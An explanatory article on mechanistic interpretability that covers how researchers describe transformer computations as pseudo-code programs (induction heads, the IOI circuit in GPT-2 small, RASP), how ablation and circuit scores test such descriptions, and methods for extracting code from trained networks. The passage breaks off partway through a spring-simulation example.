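# Pseudo-code explanations of neural networks and how to test them

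## How neural networks come to be described as programs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network consists largely of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts gradually until the network does well on a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the steps that the trained network follows, so researchers have to work them out from its weights and behaviour, much as an engineer might work out what a program does from its machine code alone. Many researchers present their findings as a program description, a short program in pseudo-code or runnable code whose steps they claim the network follows to compute its output.

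*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that describing networks as programs rests on the idea that a network learns parameters that implement algorithms, with different parts of the network learning different steps. The paper divides the work of recovering an algorithm into three stages, in which researchers break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and then check the description. The best-known program descriptions are of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

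### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its position in the text. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use often, has twelve layers. The numbers a network computes on the way from input to output are its activations. Unlike the network's weights, they change from one input to the next.

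*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these layers in a way that much later work relies on. Each position in the text has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the vector of the token at that position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. A part in the second layer can therefore add information that only a part in the ninth layer uses.

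Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes an attention pattern: a set of shares, adding up to 1, over that position and the earlier ones. When most of the share falls on one token, researchers say that the head attends to that token. The head then copies some of the information at the attended positions into the stream at the current position. In symbols, with x for the residual stream (one row per position):

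```
pattern = softmax(x · W_QK · xᵀ)
output  = pattern · x · W_OV
```

Softmax turns any row of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The first weight matrix, W_QK, determines where the head attends, and the second, W_OV, determines what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separate, so a researcher can study them one at a time.

The other main component of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron). It multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It does not move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of the small models they analysed, and said they had had much less success in understanding MLPs.

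After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The gap between two tokens' logits determines their relative odds. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the token with the higher logit. Training lowers the loss, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens.

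### The induction program

Elhage and colleagues looked for algorithms in very small transformers, with at most two layers and attention heads only. In the two-layer models they found heads whose behaviour fits a short program:

1. Search the earlier text for the current token.
2. If it occurred before, copy the token that followed it.
3. If it did not, do nothing.

Elhage and colleagues called these attention heads induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and arrives at "Ada" again, the program outputs "Lovelace". The rule holds for any A and B, unlike a memorised table of word pairs. Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English can't help, and the heads still attended to the positions that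 the program picks out.

This takes two heads. A single head in the first layer can compare the current token with earlier tokens, but it needs to attend to the token after the match. So a head in the first layer copies the identity of each token to the next position. A head in the second layer compares the current token with those copies, attends to the position where the copy matches, and copies the token at that position. This account explains why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

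The claim is weaker for larger models. Their weights are harder to analyse, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. Such a head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). A head can pass both tests without using the two-head mechanism. Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's tendency to predict better the more preceding text it has. They rated their evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only models, and as medium and correlational in large ones.

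In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found a fairly simple structure in the weight matrices that implement an induction head in a two-layer transformer. They proved, for a minimal version of the task and a modified architecture, that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of weight space. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the head's appearance.

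### Circuits and ablation

The two heads behind the induction program form a small circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) defines the term by treating the model as a graph. The nodes are parts such as attention heads, the edges are the routes by which one part affects another, and a circuit is a subset of both that is responsible for some behaviour. A circuit shows where a computation happens, but not what each part means or the order in which the steps take place.

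To find out whether a part belongs to a circuit, researchers use ablation. They run the network, overwrite the activation of that part, and see whether the output changes. They have three common choices for the replacement:

- zero ablation puts in a zero;
- mean ablation puts in the average activation of that part over some reference set of inputs;
- resampling puts in the activation that the same part produces on another input.

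Suppose a part produces 5 on half of all inputs and 7 on the other half. Zero ablation replaces this output with 0, which is far from anything the later layers received in training. Mean ablation replaces it with 6, which is within the normal range but also never occurs. Resampling replaces it with 5 or 7. According to *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), zero ablation removes both the average and the variation around it, whereas mean ablation keeps the average. Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation because later parts may depend on the average as a constant, and because zeros gave noisy results. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that resampling became a common alternative through causal scrubbing, a test of whole explanations. It also warns that the result of an ablation depends on the replacement value, a choice researchers often leave implicit.

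*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used ablation on three language models, setting the output of every induction head to zero and then having the models predict synthetic sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the model with 3 billion did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random made little or no difference. The result would mean much less without this control, because removing enough of any network will damage it.

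Even with a control, ablation may show only that some parts matter for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up. But ablating one task's circuit reduced accuracy on the other tasks nearly as much. With one of the two extraction methods, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit; with the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were specific to their tasks, but the neurons varied so much from one example to the next that few recurred. If the parts that matter for addition matter as much for answering science questions, listing them does little to explain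 how the model adds, and a program description has to explain that.

### A program for finding the right name

Wang and colleagues supplied one for a task in ordinary English. They gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the sentence, and the task goes by the name of indirect object identification, or IOI. Over 100,000 such prompts, the logit of the right name exceeded the logit of the other name by 3.56 on average. Wang and colleagues offered a program of three steps, in substance:

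1. List the names that have occurred so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and assigned one main group of heads to each step. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the token has occurred before, and where. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) bring this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". These heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

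The groups of heads match the steps less closely than the numbering suggests. No group makes a list of names, and the duplicate token heads already do part of step 2. The heads also don't delete "John", which stays in the stream while the name movers attend to it less.

Some of the evidence is direct. Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of single names through the W_OV matrix of the name mover heads and converted the result to logits. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

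Other results fit the program less well. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they knocked out all the name mover heads together, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been copying names took over. Another gap is that the study did not intervene on the MLPs in its main experiments, even though the model could no longer do the task when all MLPs after the first layer were knocked out. The program also has no name left to output when a sentence repeats both names, a case in which the model does worse.

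GPT-2 small also gets some IOI prompts wrong that the program gets right. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy is 79.7%. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, but they count an answer as correct whenever the model ranks the right name above the other name, even if it ranks some other word first.

### RASP, a language for transformer programs

A step written in English, such as "drop any name that occurs more than once", doesn't specify how a transformer could carry it out. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed a small programming language, RASP, in which every line has a counterpart in the transformer architecture. A RASP program handles two kinds of object: sequences with one entry per token, and tables of ones and zeros with one row and one column per token. RASP has three basic operations.

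An element-wise operation changes each entry of a sequence on its own, or combines two sequences entry by entry. For example, adding 1 to the sequence of positions [0, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3]. The operation `select` compares every position with every other and marks in a table which pairs meet a condition. The operation `aggregate` takes such a table and a sequence. For each row of the table, it averages the sequence's entries at the positions marked in that row.

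Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, who built a compiler from RASP to transformer weights, give the rough correspondence:

| In RASP | In a transformer |
|---|---|
| sequence | contents of the residual stream |
| element-wise operation | MLP layer |
| `select` | attention pattern |
| `select` followed by `aggregate` | attention head |

RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat a step as often as the input requires.

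Counting how often each token occurs makes a good first program. Take the four-token input § a b a, where § is a marker for the beginning of the text. Weiss and colleagues model a type of transformer in which a position can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so the first "a" can find the second. The program begins with `select(tokens, tokens, ==)`, which marks for every token the positions that hold the same token:

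| | § | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **§** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **a** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **b** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **a** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A person would now count the ones in each row. But `aggregate` can only average, and so can an attention head, since its shares always add up to 1. Weiss and colleagues get round this with the marker. They let every row select the marker's position too:

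| | § | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **§** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **a** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **a** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Then they average the sequence [1, 0, 0, 0], which has a 1 at the marker and a 0 everywhere else. A row with n marked positions gives 1/n, so the result is [1, 1/3, 1/2, 1/3]. An element-wise operation inverts each entry and subtracts 1 for the marker, which leaves [0, 2, 1, 2]: "a" occurs twice and "b" once. The 0 belongs to the marker itself, and Weiss and colleagues simply write § in its place. The whole program is short:

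```
same     = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
widened  = same or select(indices, 0, ==)
marker   = 1 if indices == 0 else 0
fraction = aggregate(widened, marker)
count    = 1 / fraction - 1
```

The program needs one attention head in one layer. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer of that size to count tokens, without any hint of the program. The transformer scored 100% on test inputs, and its attention pattern closely resembled the second table.

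The induction program also goes into code. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, wrote it in a restricted version of RASP whose `aggregate` can take the smallest or largest marked entry as well as the average. Slightly shortened, it reads:

```
previous = shift_right(tokens, 1)
match    = firsts(previous, tokens)
output   = index_select(tokens, match)
```

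On the input A B C A, the first line gives every position the token before it: nothing, A, B, C. At the final A, the second line finds position 1, the first position whose previous token was A. The third line copies the token at position 1, which is B.

If A has occurred twice, with different tokens after it, this program copies the token after the first occurrence. The English rule doesn't specify which token to copy, and a head that attended equally to both would blend them. The program also uses attention three times in sequence, once per line, while the circuit that Elhage and colleagues found has two heads in sequence, the second of which matches and copies at the same time. Zhou and colleagues use programs of this kind to predict which tasks a transformer will learn well enough to handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. They do not claim that transformers learn the weights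 such a program would compile to.

Weiss and colleagues had the same difficulty with networks they had trained themselves. Their program for reversing a sequence first computes the length of the input by averaging evenly over all positions, then uses the length to fetch each token from the opposite end. A transformer trained on the task was 99.99% accurate. Its second layer attended as the program prescribes, but the head in its first layer attended more to the last position than to the others. For sorting, their program needs two layers, but one-layer transformers still averaged 99.0% accuracy. These apparently counted how often each possible token occurred and used the counts to produce the sorted sequence, which works because the set of tokens was small and fixed.

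Anyone can read these programs and check by hand that they give the right answers. What shows that the network runs them?

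## What a program description claims

What a program description claims depends on what it means for a network to run a program, and researchers do not yet agree on that. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that mechanistic interpretability has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. The glossary of *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines "circuit", "intervention" and most of its other terms. It defines "mechanistic explanation" only informally, as a symbolic algorithm that people can understand, and lists the formal definition as "N/A".

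### Program, correspondence and domain

A description that anyone can test needs three parts:

- a program, which lists the steps and the variables they compute;
- a correspondence, which matches each variable to activations in the network;
- a domain, the set of inputs that the description covers.

Wang and colleagues gave all three for indirect object identification (IOI). The program is their list of three steps. The correspondence assigns groups of attention heads to the steps and specifies the token where each group acts, such as the second "John" for the duplicate token heads. The domain is the set of sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In each one, the person named twice gives something to the other person.

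Without the correspondence, the three steps only describe a way of solving the task, and no measurement inside GPT-2 small could contradict them. Without the domain, nobody could tell whether a sentence with three names counts as a test.

Published pseudo-code often consists of the program alone. Zhou and colleagues wrote an induction program in RASP with a variable called `previous`, but they didn't match that variable to an attention head. That suits their purpose of predicting which tasks transformers learn well. But a reader who finds only the code can't tell whether its author offers it as a solution to a task or as an account of a network.

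### Faithful, complete and predictive

Write N(x) for the network's output on an input x, P(x) for the program's output, and D for the domain.

The program is predictive if P(x) = N(x) on inputs in D that were not used to write it, including inputs on which the network makes mistakes. If the two differ on any such input, the program is not predictive.

The program is faithful if its steps, as well as its outputs, match the network's. The activations matched to a variable must encode that variable's value, and later parts of the network must use the value as the program does. A researcher can test this by setting those activations to what they would be if the variable had another value. The claim is refuted if the network's output does not change as the program's output does when the variable is given that value.

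The program is complete if it includes everything that affects the network's behaviour on D. A researcher can refute a claim of completeness by changing an activation that has no counterpart in the program and finding that the output changes on some input in D.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how a program description might be refuted. Duplicate token heads and induction heads send the S-inhibition heads a signal about the repeated name. The three-step program suggests that this signal is the name itself, "John", but they found that it is mainly the position where the name first appeared. When they replaced the output of the duplicate token and induction heads with their output on a sentence that repeats a different name at the same positions, the logit difference fell less than 8% as much as it did when they replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads. When they altered the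 position signal instead, it fell at least 88% as much. A program with a variable for the name at this point could therefore give the right answer on every prompt and still not be faithful.

A program can also mispredict the answer even when every step in it matches the network, because it leaves out a part of the network that affects the answer.

### Same outputs, different steps

Quicksort and mergesort are two standard ways to sort a list. Quicksort picks one item, the pivot, puts the smaller items before it and the larger items after it, and then sorts each group the same way. Mergesort cuts the list in half by position, sorts each half, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items.

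Take the list 2, 4, 1, 3, with the first item as the pivot. Just before the last stage, the two procedures hold different things:

| | Before the last stage | Output | Output if someone first swaps the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort | [1], pivot 2, [3, 4] | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| Mergesort | [2, 4] and [1, 3] | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Quicksort and merge sort return the same output for every list of numbers, which makes them input-output equivalent. Comparing outputs therefore can't reveal which one a machine runs, however many lists are tested. Swapping the two sorted groups just before the machine combines them does reveal it. Quicksort joins its groups end to end, so the swap puts its output in the wrong order, while merge sort gives the same output whichever half comes first.

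Cognitive scientists have long made the same distinction. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes it in Zenon Pylyshyn's terms. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and functional architecture. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, can establish only weak equivalence.

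Many tests of explanations rely on outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, traced a number of these tests to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The same steps on the same input do give the same result, so a program whose outputs differ from the network's must be wrong somewhere. But different steps can also give the same result, as when quicksort and mergesort sort the same list of numbers.

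*When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) questions whether there is a single notion of sameness for algorithms. Competent programmers may disagree, for example, about whether quicksort is one algorithm or a different one for each kind of item and each ordering. This makes it hard to say how closely a program's steps must agree with a network's. A correspondence makes the question more manageable because the program then has to match the network only in the variables it names. A coarse program therefore has less to match, and one with only an input and an output has no intermediate steps that could be wrong.

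### Six ways to be wrong

A program description can fail in at least six ways:

1. Wrong outputs. The IOI program answers "Mary" on a prompt where GPT-2 small prefers "John".
2. Right outputs by other steps. The program sorts tokens by comparing them, while the network counts how often each one occurs.
3. Right steps assigned to the wrong parts. The description has the name mover heads detect the repetition and the duplicate token heads copy the answer.
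4. Missing steps. The IOI program has no step for the heads that lower the score of the right name.
5. A domain drawn too wide. The author of the IOI program offers it for every English sentence with two names in it.
6. A statement too vague to fail. "These heads help the model keep track of names."

The IOI program has no steps for two groups of heads in the 26-head circuit, so a circuit can be more complete than the program that goes with it. The first group is the negative name mover heads, which attend to names as the name movers do but lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model hedge and avoid a large loss when it is wrong. The second group is the eight backup name mover heads, which took over from the name movers in the knockout experiment. These matter mostly after an ablation, so someone who only wants to describe the intact model might reasonably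 leave them out.

To test the domain, Wang and colleagues added a sentence in the middle of the prompt that also repeats the other name, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred "John" to "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding text was not enough to cause the increase. These results are not evidence against the program on its 15 templates.

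An unsuitable domain can also hide a wrong meaning. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that must choose a gender when translating "the doctor" into Spanish, and a neuron that makes it choose the masculine "el". If, in the available data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, then "the person is a doctor" and "the person is male" describe the neuron equally well. Only the first description implies that the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias. Distinguishing the two requires an input from outside the data, such as a man who is not a doctor.

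### What a circuit score leaves untested

Most of the numbers that researchers publish in support of a program are scores for a circuit. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define such a score exactly. They take pairs of inputs that call for different answers, such as "The keys on the cabinet" (clean) and "The key on the cabinet" (corrupted). They run the model on the clean input, but every connection outside the circuit carries what it would carry on the corrupted input. With z for the output of an earlier part in the current run and z′ for its output in the corrupted run, each part of the model receives

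```
input = sum of z  over connections in the circuit
      + sum of z′ over all other connections
```

They then measure how strongly the model still prefers "are" to "is". The score is (m − b′) / (b − b′), where b is the intact model's preference on the clean input, b′ is its preference on the corrupted input, and m is the preference with the circuit alone. A score of 1 means the circuit preserves the whole behaviour. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that use 1–2% of them and preserve at least 85% of the performance. They also found that a circuit can share most of its parts with a known one and still score badly.

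This calculation doesn't depend on what anyone thinks the parts do. If Wang and colleagues had swapped the descriptions of the name mover heads and the duplicate token heads, their circuit would have scored the same. A program also gives every variable a meaning, and those meanings need a separate test.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore scores the two tasks separately. One track tests how well a method finds the parts and connections that matter. The other tests how well it finds where the network stores a given variable. A match counts as successful if changing the variable in the program has the same effect on the output as changing the matched activations in the network.

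Mueller and colleagues also point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the parts that help with a task, and finding all the parts that affect it, for better or worse. They propose a measure for each, both based on the curve of the score f across circuit sizes. The first is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The second is the area between the curve and f = 1, so 0 is best. A circuit that leaves out harmful parts can outperform the full model and push f above 1, which improves the first measure and worsens the second. Mueller and colleagues recommend the second measure to anyone who wants to explain the full algorithm. By that standard, an explanation should include the negative name mover heads.

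*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines circuits so that their nodes can be whole components or features, which are units of what the activations represent. A circuit whose nodes have labels such as "plural subject" is already close to a program. But each label is a separate claim that the circuit's score does not test.

### How known circuits fare

A high score doesn't guarantee that a circuit contains everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and gives the answer if either of them finds it. One of the two is enough to reproduce the behaviour perfectly, yet it is only half the story. They therefore set three criteria. Here F is the average logit difference, M the whole model, C the circuit (with everything outside it ablated) and K a set of heads to remove:

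| Criterion | Requirement | Result for the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | a gap of 0.46, or 13% of F(M) |
| Completeness | for every K within C, removing K leaves C and M with similar scores | small gaps for random sets and for whole groups of heads; gaps of up to 3.09 for sets from a targeted search |
| Minimality | for every head in C there is some K whose removal makes that head matter | every head shifts the score by at least 1% of F(M) |

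In the example with two parallel circuits, the completeness test removes the known circuit from both the description and the model. This leaves nothing of the description, but the model still works. For the IOI circuit, there are far too many possible sets of heads to try them all, so Wang and colleagues built some sets one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap between the circuit and the model. The largest gap they found, 3.09, is 87% of the model's full logit difference, and they could not interpret most of the sets that produced such gaps. They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was about as faithful, but random sets were enough to show that it was incomplete.

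Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar ideas into statistical tests, three of them strict:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit is about as likely to outperform the model as the model is to outperform the circuit.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains has no statistical relation to the performance of the intact model.
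- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing a superfluous one, which the researchers add at random for comparison.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two were in transformers that Lindner and colleagues' compiler had built from RASP programs, so the true circuit was known. The other four came from trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
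|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled (two circuits) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

A circuit that does even slightly worse than the model on every input fails the equivalence test. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

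Shi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues reached seemingly contradictory results on minimality because they measured different things. Wang and colleagues tested whether each head matters after they removed some well-chosen others. Shi and colleagues removed connections from the otherwise intact circuit, and could remove about 20% of them in the IOI circuit and about half in the circuit for later years with little effect on the score.

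The circuits did better on looser tests. The IOI circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues therefore had good evidence that the circuits from trained models are not arbitrary but also not exactly right, and a pass-or-fail result can't convey both findings.

### Plausibility and degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg had argued for a graded standard four years earlier. They also distinguished plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

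A particular risk of pseudo-code is that people may believe it because it resembles how they would do the task themselves. The IOI program is roughly what a person would do, but that is no evidence that GPT-2 small does it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could judge it would already understand the model. They also exclude correct answers supplied by people. A program scored against those answers would gain credit for the correct answer "Mary" on a prompt where the network answers "John".

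They argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree because an explanation is an approximation and so loses information. It will always depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs, and critics will always find them. If one such input is enough to make a method unfaithful, then every method is unfaithful, and the word doesn't help anyone choose between them. They suggest asking instead for which models and tasks, or for which regions of the input space, an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

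The first step of this argument is weaker for programs than for looser kinds of explanation, such as heat maps over the words of a text. A program that ignores the exact numbers in a network's vectors loses information but can still be right about every input, as with the compiled transformers. The argument seems about right for trained language models. The second suggestion amounts to stating a domain.

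### Is there one right program?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness over a set of data to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer are close to the model's own. They also say an explanation should be "runnable", meaning that it can be turned into working code, and "locatable", meaning that its stages correspond to places in the network.

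The steps of a real program don't always line up with single layers. In the IOI circuit, for example, the four S-inhibition heads carry out one step but are spread over two layers. A correspondence that maps the step to named heads avoids this problem.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and claim that each network contains one idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to match. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. They argue that it would be a miracle for networks to predict new data so well if their internal computations did not reflect real structure in the world. Similarly, if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations respond to interventions as it predicts, they argue that it would be a miracle if the explanation were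 far from the network's own.

This is a reason to expect some structure, but not to expect only one. Other researchers have found several programs that fit the same network. An explanation can also match the network perfectly without being good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a complete record of the network's arithmetic is always available and exactly right, but too long to help anyone understand it. How much detail to keep depends on the purpose. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a safety guarantee needs a more detailed one. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adopts Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction and likewise holds that the quality of an explanation depends on the user's goals and abilities.

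### Checks that can fail

A check is worth little if a false explanation would pass it as easily as a true one. Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise this objection to a method from Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. In that method, one copy of a language model turns an activation into an English description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. The description scores higher the closer the second activation is to the original.

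Suppose the description is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the first half. The second half is the actual explanation, but replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is guessing the reader's social class, might have little effect on the score. The score does depend somewhat on whether claims are true. Anthropic's researchers found that deleting true claims from descriptions hurt the score more than deleting false ones. But Šekrst and Geld reply that those claims were all about the input text, not what the state does.

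Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their explanation was that the model first identifies the state as Texas and then the capital as Austin. When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had played no such role, the answer would have stayed the same and the explanation would have failed. Interventions still need care, because causal scrubbing can also pass false explanations.

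When faithfulness is a matter of degree, a program description is harder to refute, because almost any result shows that the program is faithful to some extent. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes fixing numerical thresholds before the analysis. It argues that without them, readers can't tell whether a researcher has found a mechanism or fitted a story to noise, even for a claim as familiar as "this head is an induction head". For the IOI program, a researcher might require in advance that the program match the model's preferred name on 99% of new prompts from the 15 templates, and that changing the position signal reverse that preference in 90% of cases. A result of 70% on either test would then refute the description, though not the claim that these heads help the model keep track of names.

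## Extracting programs from trained networks

Wang and colleagues worked out their program for indirect object identification by hand, through a long series of experiments on one task in one model. Other researchers have built methods that turn a network into code automatically. One method trains a special kind of network whose weights convert directly into a program, so the code matches the network by design. Another rewrites the weights of an ordinary transformer, and the evidence that the code matches the network is a theorem followed by a measurement. A third has a language model write code that imitates a single attention head, and the evidence for the match is a measurement alone.

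### Networks built to be readable

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, designed a transformer that can be converted into a program after training. In an ordinary transformer, every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the contributions of different parts overlap in the same numbers. In a Transformer Program, each output has its own section of the stream, which holds one variable. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), if there are m variables that can each take k values, the stream at each position is a row of m × k zeros and ones. A part of the network selects the variable it reads using another row, of length m, with a single 1.

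Gradient descent can't directly adjust a discrete choice such as which variable to read, because there is nothing halfway between reading variable 3 and reading variable 4. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained a probability distribution over the possible choices and derived a discrete program from it. The program describes the discrete network completely, so nobody needs to test whether the two match, and researchers can check it with software that searches programs for errors. But the method doesn't help explain networks that are already trained. Friedman and colleagues say they set out to design a more interpretable transformer, not to extract rules from an existing one.

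Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, adapted the idea to tasks with ordinary numbers. The residual stream of their Discrete Transformer is a list of numbers, and each component appends its output to the list. An attention head copies a number from one position. Very small MLPs do the arithmetic, usually taking two numbers and returning one. The network's output is a weighted sum of the whole list.

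Each part has to select the numbers it reads, and training gradually turns these selections from soft to hard. Every candidate has a score. Softmax, applied to the scores after dividing them by a temperature, gives each candidate a share. Suppose two candidates hold the values 10 and 20 and have scores of 2 and 1:

| Temperature | Share of the first | Share of the second | Value read |
|---|---|---|---|
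| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 14.75 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 12.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.0005 |

Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 10 to 0.1 during training. They also added random noise to the scores to explore more options early in training, and gradually replaced softmax with sparsemax, a similar function that can give a candidate a share of exactly zero.

### Soft model, hard model and code

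The soft network used in training is therefore not quite the same as the hard version that the code describes, because it reads blends of several numbers instead of only the candidate with the highest score. If the task is to average two numbers, a soft network can succeed by giving each a share of one half, but its hard version would read only one of them.

Zhang and colleagues tracked the difference between the losses of the two versions. The soft loss fell first, and the difference shrank somewhat later, around the time the top candidates settled on their final values. Code extracted between those two points would have described a network that does the task worse than the one in training.

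The extracted code can differ from the hard network as well. To translate an attention head, Zhang and colleagues check whether it follows one of two patterns, fetching either the number a fixed distance back or the largest or smallest number in a recent window. The pattern has to hold for a large share of positions, but not all of them. To translate a small MLP, they run a program that tries formulas until one fits the MLP's recorded inputs and outputs. They also drop terms with very small weights in the final sum.

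One of their tasks is to report whether exactly one of the last two bits is a 1. With x for the current bit and y for the previous one, the extracted code comes down to this:

```
v      = 3.57 · (y − 0.41) · (x − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56 · v + 0.17 · x + 0.17 · y
```

For the four possible pairs of bits (00, 01, 10 and 11), this gives 0.006, 0.995, 0.995 and −0.014, which round to the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues simplify the code further, to x + y − 2xy, which gives exactly 0, 1, 1 and 0. The short formula is much easier to read, but it doesn't show that two attention heads fetch the same previous bit, with weights of 0.07 and 0.10 in the final sum.

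On 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted code scored 100% after rounding. The exceptions were binary addition (99%), checking for balanced parentheses (98%), binary division by three (67%) and simulating motion in a magnetic field (2%). These scores compare the code with the correct answers, not with the network's answers, which matters when the network hasn't learned its task perfectly. On the magnetic field task, the network's mean squared error was 112, or a typical error of about 10.6, and the code's typical error was also 10.6. So the network never learned the task, and the code may well describe accurately what the network does instead, but the 2% score doesn't measure that.

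The design of the network also influences which algorithm it learns. To find the larger of two numbers, a Discrete Transformer normally computes y + ReLU(x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, training produced an attention head that fetches the larger number directly. In a simulation of a spring, the usual program was

```
y(t) = y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t)
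```

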